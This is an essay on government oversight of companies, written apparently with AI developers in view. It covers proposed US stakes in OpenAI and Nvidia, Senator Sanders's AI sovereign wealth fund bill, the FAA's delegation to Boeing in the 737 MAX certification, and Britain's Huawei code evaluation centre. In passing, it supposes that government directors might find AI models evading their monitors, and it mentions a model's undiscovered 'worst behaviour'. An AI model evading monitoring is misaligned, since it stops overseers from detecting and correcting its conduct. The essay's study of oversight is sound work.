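In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI had suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share of the growth that AI produces. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Anthropic, which has a separate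 trust that elects some of its directors, stayed out of the plan.

A 5 per cent stake in a company worth a trillion dollars would be worth $50 billion, but it would give the government little power or information. The government could not block an ordinary shareholder vote or elect a director by itself. A shareholder in a Delaware company such as OpenAI can demand certain board records if it has a proper reason, but not test results or access to a model. The company could offer more by contract, but no reports of the talks mention this.

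By November Trump had turned to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Its board had dismissed chief executive Jensen Huang over alleged misconduct and reinstated him within two weeks, reportedly after intense lobbying by the White House. Trump said afterwards that he had thought about taking a stake and that it was "probably not too late." As of 2 December he had not raised the idea with Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The government has no obvious way to pay for the shares, because Nvidia, unlike Intel, has no large unpaid grants to convert.

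If the reports about the lobbying are right, the government helped decide who would run Nvidia without owning any of its shares. It would have had more effect on Nvidia's management than the Intel agreement lets the government have on Intel's management through its votes.

### Senator Sanders's fund

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would cover companies with more than 200 million dollars in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, or advanced robotics. For AI services, the threshold is a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares until the government owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving existing owners' stake. The government would get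 half of every class of share, including any with special voting rights. If a company later issued more shares, for example to its employees, it would owe the government more as well.

Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business within 90 days. Sanders wants to prevent a large technology company from hiding its AI work in a business that the fund does not own.

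An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The President would choose its seven members from lists supplied by leaders in Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission would cast the government's votes and put as many representatives on each company's board as those votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block anything that needed a majority. It could not pass a measure that every other shareholder opposed, but shareholders would rarely be so united in a company with many owners.

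The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would let them pursue these aims even when this harmed the other owners, who could not sue them for it. The five aims can conflict, and the bill does not rank them. A representative who voted to delay a model for safety and one who voted to release it to keep the company solvent could both claim to be following the law.

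The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth 7 trillion dollars. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give every American about 1,000 dollars. Under the bill, payments should not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. AI developers that spend more than they earn pay no dividends. If voters expected an annual cheque, the commission would be under pressure to make the companies profitable quickly.

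### What a government director could find out

Of the proposals made in 2026, only Sanders's would clearly give the government more information. Government directors who made up half a board could insist on seeing almost any record. They could also ask which models the company was running without first showing that any law covered those models, which would avoid the jurisdiction problem.

The usefulness of the answers would depend on who asks the questions. The bill reserves one of the commission's seven places for someone with experience of AI. But it excludes anyone who has worked for a covered company in the past two years, so any commissioner who once worked for one would have left several generations of models ago. Commissioners also may not work for such a company for five years after they leave the commission. The commission could hire its own experts and pay them from the fund, but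 the bill caps their salaries at a government rate of under 200,000 dollars a year, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. These rules protect the commission's independence but limit its expertise. The Board of Control faced a similar choice between outsiders and men who had served the East India Company.

The bill does not require the directors to pass safety information to a regulator. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, but a separate annual report on its work in the boardrooms would leave out confidential company information. Read literally, the bill might also leave the government's directors out of that report entirely. The report covers commissioners who sit on the companies' boards, but another clause bars commissioners from sitting on them.

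The commission could compare companies, which would be an unusual advantage. If its directors at two developers both found models evading their monitors, the commission would know more about the problem than either company did. But the bill forbids it to use its votes to coordinate competition between companies. It could presumably ask each company to fix the fault, but asking both to delay their next models until they had fixed it might be illegal, even though each would be most willing to wait if its rival did too.

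Even good directors learn mainly what reaches the board. In February 2026 a director at Anthropic would have seen a favourable recommendation on Mythos Preview, because the company had not yet found the model's worst behaviour. Slade's expedition to Persia is a better example of how a government can learn about a company's operations. He and his experts saw the oilfields themselves, before the government owned any shares.

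Congress could also require the same information by law without buying anything. Supporters of public ownership can answer that Congress has had years to pass such a law and has not. But a legislature that will not pass a reporting rule seems even less likely to take half of every large AI company.

### When the owner is also the regulator

The most common objection to government stakes is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a company worth 3 trillion dollars would be worth 60 billion, and points out that this would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that a government with large stakes would also want to keep the companies from failing.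 The bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing company, but Congress could still find the money elsewhere.

The larger the government's stake in a company, the more it loses on its shares by delaying a model. Suppose a two-month delay would reduce the company's value by 10 billion dollars but prevent some harm to the public. Assume private owners count only their own losses, while the government counts both the harm to the public and the loss on its shares. The government would lose 0.5 billion dollars by delaying if it held a 5 per cent stake, and 5 billion if it held 50 per cent.

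| Expected harm that a delay would prevent | Private owners | Government with no stake | Government with 5 per cent | Government with 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion dollars | Release | Delay | Release | Release |
| 1 billion dollars | Release | Delay | Delay | Release |
| 8 billion dollars | Release | Delay | Delay | Delay |

The larger the government's stake, the more harm it will tolerate before it orders a delay, but in every row it is at least as cautious as the private owners. Buying half the company therefore makes the government more lenient if it can already block a release as a regulator. Where it has no such power, as with most internal use of models, a half-share would let it prevent the worst harms when nobody else would.

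The government with no stake may also be too cautious. It ignores the company's 10 billion dollar loss from a delay, so it orders one even to prevent a fairly small harm. The public shares some of that loss if people must wait for a useful product, although rival companies would gain some of the money. A defender of a 5 per cent stake could therefore say that it would make officials weigh the harm against the loss from delay.

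They already have some reason to do that. The federal government takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits, a larger fraction than the stake OpenAI reportedly discussed giving it. Shares create a more immediate interest, though. A developer that makes no profit may pay little tax for years, but its share price can fall on the day a regulator announces an investigation.

The government can also profit from its own decisions without owning shares. Under a January 2026 rule, it receives a share of the proceeds when it approves certain sales of AI chips to China. If it also owned part of Nvidia, it would gain twice from approving an export that its security officials might want to stop.

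Separating the owner from the regulator would reduce the conflict. Sanders's commission would be independent of the agencies that write and enforce AI rules, and its members could own no AI shares. But the commission would be part of the Treasury, which has an interest in the fund's income, and members of Congress would vote on AI laws while their constituents received payments from the fund. The American government separates the two roles even less in its existing investments. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research group in New York, told Mint that the government's growing portfolio had many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer".

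### Favouritism and political vetoes

By December 2026 the second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a research group that favours free markets, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The government buys from many companies, regulates their rivals and issues their permits, so it has many ways to help those it partly owns. The Intel papers support his concern because they mention help with customers as a reason to accept the government as a shareholder.

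Sanders and Altman could both answer that the government would have no favourite if it owned the same share of every leading AI company. This is a good answer for the leading companies, but the government would still have an interest in protecting them from smaller firms and from free models that anyone can download, because competition from either would reduce the value of its fund. Sanders's bill partly avoids this by taking half of any AI company that passes the $200 million threshold.

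Vetoes can also serve a politician's own interests. Granite City's steelworkers benefited when Lutnick intervened, and the government had a stated security reason for keeping American plants open. But a president who can save jobs in a town may choose the town for its votes. U.S. Steel's charter makes this more likely because it gives the decision to a named politician. A president may also have a personal financial interest in a company. CBS News reports that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, although the White House says independent managers make his investment decisions.

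A government can limit the danger by restricting its veto to a few subjects and requiring written reasons. The Treasury restricted its veto this way in 1914, but in a private letter that did not bind it. A public list of subjects in a company's charter, like U.S. Steel's, is better in that respect. Sanders's bill has no such list, so the commission could vote on anything that came before the shareholders. The bill relies on fixed terms, members from both parties and published votes to keep politics out.

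Sanders would disagree that politics should stay out. He argues that AI developers built their models from the writing and other work of hundreds of millions of people, and that the public should be able to slow AI down as well as share in the profits. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, similarly argue that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends." Public ownership would give voters some responsibility for decisions that a few executives and investors now make. This argument is much stronger for Sanders's commission, which would have to publish its votes, than for the Intel deal. In that deal, the government promised to vote with management, and the public learned how officials had obtained the stake only because an investor sued.

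The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January. Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it if it passed. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the stakes the government already owns.

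## Approval that relies on the firm's own experts: Boeing and the FAA

A manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft design in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. Governments mostly lack this power over AI models. But the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the product thoroughly, but they work for the company the FAA is regulating.

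The arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The most detailed account used here is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

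### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. For more than 50 years, the FAA has let qualified people outside the agency make some of these findings. Regulators in other countries do the same. An engineer who has worked on a flight-control system for years can usually judge it better than an official who sees it occasionally. This is Dessein's argument for delegation, and it depends on the company and the regulator wanting nearly the same thing.

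The FAA meant to delegate the well-understood, low-risk parts of a design and keep the novel or safety-critical parts, but in practice it delegated far more. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft. For the MAX, the FAA gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, and by November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91.

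### From company engineer to FAA specialist

A Boeing engineer designs a system and prepares the evidence that it meets the rules. An authorised representative, who is also a Boeing employee, examines the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the system complies. An FAA specialist is then supposed to review the representative's work, concentrating on the greatest risks. The government pays the specialist, but Boeing pays and supervises both the engineer and the representative, so the representative's career depends on the company whose work they judge.

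The FAA used to appoint each representative individually and give them a regular contact on its staff. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which gives the authority to a company and lets an experienced company choose its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA, partly so that the agency's experts would have fewer questions to answer.

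The change saved the FAA time, but the agency lost some of the information it used to receive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only about technical points of compliance. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

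The FAA can still remove a representative, but it seldom does. In one case under the older system, the FAA refused to renew a man's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about his work. Pressure from a manager can affect an employee much sooner. In a Boeing survey of its representatives in November 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The MAX programme's two most senior managers told the House Transportation Committee that they knew about the survey but did not think pressure was a significant problem.

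The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers to supervise these 1,500 people, or one for every 62. Only six of the 24 were senior engineers, and they also had their own certification work. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

### A new system described as an old one

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits close to the ground. To make the engines fit, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

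This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could push the nose up further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one steep, high-speed test turn, the force on the control column also did not change as smoothly as FAA rules require.

Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, this software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight.

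In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its authorised representatives knew about it, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

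Boeing also had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so that requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. By comparison, Boeing paid the FAA $12 million in a 2015 settlement over 13 investigations into other failures, with a possible $24 million more if it broke the terms.

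In the spring of 2013, Boeing staff met to discuss what to call the MCAS software. According to the minutes, "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. They decided to use the name inside the company but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

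Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had expressly called it new. The committee accepts that the FAA knew the system existed, but complains that Boeing did not emphasize it enough. An earlier report by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail.

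### The redesign of March 2016

Test flights then showed that the MAX also needed help to meet the FAA's stall requirements at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the heads of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let the MCAS software move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Boeing did not then do a new analysis of what would happen if one or more parts of the system failed.

Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual. Boeing told the agency that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope," and the FAA approved the removal. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had left MCAS out to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful to them.

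Three FAA offices dealt with MCAS, and each knew something different.

| FAA office | Its role | What it knew about the redesign before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decides what training pilots need | Nothing, although it agreed to take MCAS out of the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervises Boeing's certification work | Nothing, because Boeing did not update its certification plans or notify the office |
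| Aircraft Certification Office | Takes part in test flights | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but they did not tell the other offices |

The officials who approved the manual therefore thought they were leaving out a minor function that pilots would almost never encounter. They relied on a description that had gone out of date the same day they gave their approval. When a company keeps changing its product, as an AI developer does when it keeps training a model, a regulator can keep up only if the company has to report significant changes.

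Knowledge of MCAS was scattered within Boeing too. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found a slow response to it catastrophic. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him directly. Even if the FAA had questioned Teal, he could not have told it the most important facts about MCAS.

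Some of Boeing's engineers noticed the danger. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's efforts to adjust the stabiliser, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them and concluded there was "No real requirement violation". Boeing made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the exchange.

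### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser controls. That flight's captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log.

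In early November, Boeing and the FAA each sent airlines safety instructions that did not mention MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had activated MCAS four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*).

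### What the investigators concluded

The House committee found that Boeing had made bad technical assumptions under commercial pressure and withheld crucial information, and that the FAA had delegated too much with too little supervision. It documented four instances in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, Boeing discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

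The Department of Transportation inspector general's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), was less accusatory but in some ways more worrying. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model, and Boeing's programme did not ensure that representatives were independent enough.

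Better enforcement alone would not have been enough, because a representative could follow the rules and still say nothing about a pilot's "catastrophic" simulator test.

### Delegation or too few staff?

The FAA may have failed because it delegated the work, or because it had too few people to supervise the delegates. It was short of staff. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to decide how many people it needed to oversee delegation. Its inspectors often reported paperwork errors that had little to do with serious risks.

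The FAA first reserved the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then passed them to Boeing. It might have kept them if it had had more engineers. The joint review team thought that specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for a separate paper on how it used the stabiliser. That paper would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

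But extra reviewers would also have needed better documents. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment alone.

A staff shortage also does little to explain why people didn't pass on what they knew. Boeing's representatives knew about the simulator test, and FAA test staff knew about the redesign, but neither group told the officials who were deciding about pilot training. Hiring more specialists also would not have changed the FAA's decisions in two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In both, the committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

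In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the safety staff answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

Delegation explains more of the failure than staffing does, but the evidence suggests the problem was how the FAA delegated rather than the decision to delegate. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing's representatives asked the right questions about MCAS, which FAA officials would have had to think of themselves without company experts. The system failed afterwards because the representatives answered to Boeing's managers and had no clear way to take a concern to the FAA. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority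 over MCAS while Boeing had real authority.

This conclusion is uncertain because the committee investigated only Boeing's programme. Other manufacturers also approve most of their own work, so Boeing's management may have been a bigger problem than the FAA's system. However, the FAA let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans at the start, and more later, a practice that the joint review did not think was common elsewhere.

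### The defence of delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that no agency could certify modern aircraft without company experts, and the FAA's staffing figures support them. Replacing even a tenth of Boeing's representatives would have required 150 FAA engineers, about six times as many as the agency's Boeing office had. New engineers would also have had to learn about each aircraft from the people who designed it. In 2015 manufacturers were asking the FAA to delegate more, but unions said it could not properly supervise the delegates it already had.

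Supporters can also point to the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. The FAA said in 2018 that the death rate per passenger had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. The agency delegated certification work throughout that period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

The record is weaker evidence about the system the FAA used for the MAX. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many of those flights used designs the FAA had certified before it let companies choose their own representatives. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the death rate. The figures cover only American airlines, so they would not have included either MAX crash. The committee notes that the FAA grounded two aircraft developed under the newer system, the 787 in 2013 after battery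 fires and the MAX in 2019.

There is therefore a stronger case for using company experts than for letting the company manage them. The committee wanted the FAA to train representatives better, give them a way to report concerns directly, and remove bad ones faster. A regulator could use an AI developer's safety staff similarly if it required them to report serious test results.

### Reform after the crashes

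The FAA had begun to change its oversight before the MAX investigations finished. In March 2019 it set up an office, as a 2018 law required, to improve the delegation programme and make its decisions more consistent. It also began assembling a panel of manufacturers, safety experts and union representatives to study the programme.

Congress passed a further reform law in 2020 with support from both parties. The House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) presents the law as a result of the committee's investigation. Concern about Boeing's representatives continued after the law passed. In February 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA had taken steps against undue pressure, but doubted that the agency's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight,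 urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the report's conclusion that "much work remains".

The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations, and the Department of Transportation OIG lists two as still open. One is for the office that sets pilot training requirements to document its approvals formally and expand its written guidance. The other is for the FAA to update its rule on changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. Boeing had used that rule to get the MAX certified as the twelfth variation on a design the FAA first approved in 1967.

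## Full access to the code: Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei

FAA specialists knew MCAS mainly through documents that Boeing had written. Britain arranged much closer access to the products of Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks. From 2010, engineers at the evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, could read Huawei's source code (the instructions its programmers write) and run its equipment in test networks. But for several years Huawei did not send them all the code, and they struggled to show that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

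### Why Huawei opened the centre

Huawei won a major contract in 2005 to supply equipment for BT's national network, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Security Adviser To Review Huawei Cell*. Critics feared that the Chinese state could use such equipment to spy on communications or launch a cyberattack. Under an agreement with the British government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in November 2010. The government wanted assurance about equipment in critical networks, and Huawei wanted customers to trust its products.

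Huawei paid for the centre, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013). It also employed all the staff, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reported. But the government vetted them to the standard it requires of intelligence officers. Vetting usually took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they passed. Three failed in 2017 and had to leave.

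In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was policing itself. It wanted GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, to run the centre instead, according to The Register (2013). The National Security Adviser then reviewed the arrangement. His report, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), notes that the committee had also suggested, as a minimum, stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing staff. The government chose something close to that minimum. The engineers stayed on Huawei's payroll, and an Oversight Board began supervising the centre in early 2014.

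The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* sets out the rules for overseeing the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from Huawei, the evaluation centre, government departments and network operators. The board worked by consensus, but the chair could decide if members disagreed. GCHQ led the appointment of the evaluation centre's senior managers, and the government paid for a yearly audit of the evaluation centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

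### What the engineers did

The centre examined individual products and operators' networks that combined several of them. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The NCSC approved the programme, so Huawei could not choose which products the engineers examined.

From 2012 the centre was supposed to report each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw could endanger the whole country, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until the operators had protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

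### Matching the code to the installed software

Network equipment runs binaries, files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Huawei compiled its software in China, supplied the binaries to operators and sent the source code to Banbury. To establish that the binaries in the network came from this source code, the centre had to compile the code itself and show that the result was equivalent.

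If the engineers cannot match the source code to the installed binary, they may be studying a different program from the one operators use. Even if they find nothing wrong in the code that handles incoming messages, the installed version could have a flaw or a deliberate back door that is missing from the source code they received. If they find a flaw and Huawei corrects the source code, they cannot be sure that the correction has reached the network. Testing the equipment itself avoids this problem, but no team can test every input an attacker might send. A match also doesn't show that the code is well written.

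The centre first tried to match a product in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the part of the source code that covered the features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the next year. Until then, the engineers had worked for six years with only part of the source code they supposedly had access to.

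Even with the full code, by July 2018 the centre could reliably rebuild only one product, and no operator was able to install that version. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source code, and its build computers held leftovers from earlier projects. Huawei itself lacked some of the operational knowledge that its overseers were trying to get from it. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the NCSC had "limited confidence in Huawei's ability to understand the content of any given build".

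### The reports from 2018 to 2021

The Oversight Board's 2016 and 2017 reports concluded that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, although the 2017 report also described the missing code. In 2018 the Board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated.

| Report | Product evaluations in the previous year | Software matched to source code | Main conclusion |
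|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 1 product | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | No more confirmed | Only limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 builds | Only limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 builds | Specific faults corrected; "no overall improvement" in quality |

The 2019 report gives the most detailed evidence. The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network. It counted copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei has to correct every copy that contains it.

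| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |

This was a large improvement, but the later version still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. Fragments from ten releases also remained in the software.

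The engineers found a subtler problem in how the software copied data in memory. Huawei's rules required safe functions, which check that data will fit in the space available. On one part of the base station that handled outside traffic, about 11 per cent of direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions. Some of the source code also redefined a safe function's name so that it ran an unsafe one, and anyone who read only the line calling it would think it was safe. The report said developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it."

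In June 2018 officials went to Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where the company described how it managed software components and showed some evidence that staff followed the process. The NCSC then had engineers search Huawei's live development database for one component, OpenSSL. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities.

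### What Huawei corrected, and how fast

Huawei was much better at correcting individual faults than at changing the way it wrote software. During a visit in September 2017, the NCSC found that many products relied on an old operating system from another company. Normal support for that system would end in 2020, before some of the products were due to be retired. Huawei had not noticed the problem, and work to fix it in British networks did not begin for 18 months.

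By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), they dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25 per cent still to fix. The Oversight Board called this progress remarkable during a pandemic, because fixing many of the circuit boards required a site visit.

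In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in fixed-line network equipment, and Huawei corrected them by the agreed deadline. But the correction added a command that could turn off other security protections. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all of these flaws and every vulnerability the centre reported that year.

Huawei's engineering changed more slowly. The NCSC had asked since 2010 for better records of what went into each product. In 2016 the centre reported many of the problems that the Board later published, but Huawei rejected its findings. In 2018 the company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. By the 2020 report, the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan for the money.

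### What the centre could not establish

The centre could show that Huawei's engineering was poor and identify flaws that an attacker might use, but it could not tell from the code whether a flaw was deliberate. Someone who wanted a back door could write what looked like an ordinary mistake. The NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found, and could not rule out hidden flaws or later orders from the Chinese government.

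The centre also could not vouch for Huawei's future software. Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another that a finding about one product might not apply to another. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The Board said a single good version would not give it confidence in later ones.

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better analysis and a few badly written components, so it did not necessarily mean that the products had become worse. The Board argued that operators could protect their networks better because they now knew about the flaws.

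### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, despite two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government did not ban Huawei and allowed operators to use its equipment with restrictions. One condition was that the centre would continue its work.

In May 2020 the American government restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, including those produced in other countries. Huawei would have to redesign products to use different components. The NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some of them, and in July it advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products. The British government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

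Politics mattered too. The United States had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, and more than 30 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the January policy. The Oversight Board says it had no input into the 2020 decisions. But the centre's work had already shown how much the NCSC depended on detailed knowledge of existing products, and in 2019 the Board had warned that new products would be harder to manage. The official reason for the July decision was that the NCSC's knowledge of existing products would not apply to the redesigned equipment.

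### Was a company-funded centre independent?

Huawei paid for the centre and had executives on the Board, yet the Board unanimously approved reports containing evidence from the centre that embarrassed the company. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year and found no major concerns about its independence, but did not assess the quality of its technical work. The NCSC reviewed that work separately and called the centre's expertise world-class.

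The centre's engineers were in a much stronger position than Boeing's authorised representatives, because they reported directly to the government and to Huawei's customers.

Reports critical of Huawei do not fully prove the centre's independence, because outsiders could not tell whether its staff had left out other flaws. Admitting careless programming was also less dangerous for Huawei than admitting espionage, so the reports are stronger evidence that the centre would expose bad engineering than that it would expose a back door.

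Huawei's ownership also caused practical problems. In 2019 the centre released three reports to Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had them, although all concerned minor issues. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over its money and staff expired that December, and Huawei was late in renewing it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine in 2020. When the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in 2019, the restrictions also covered the centre and delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company, still owned by Huawei.

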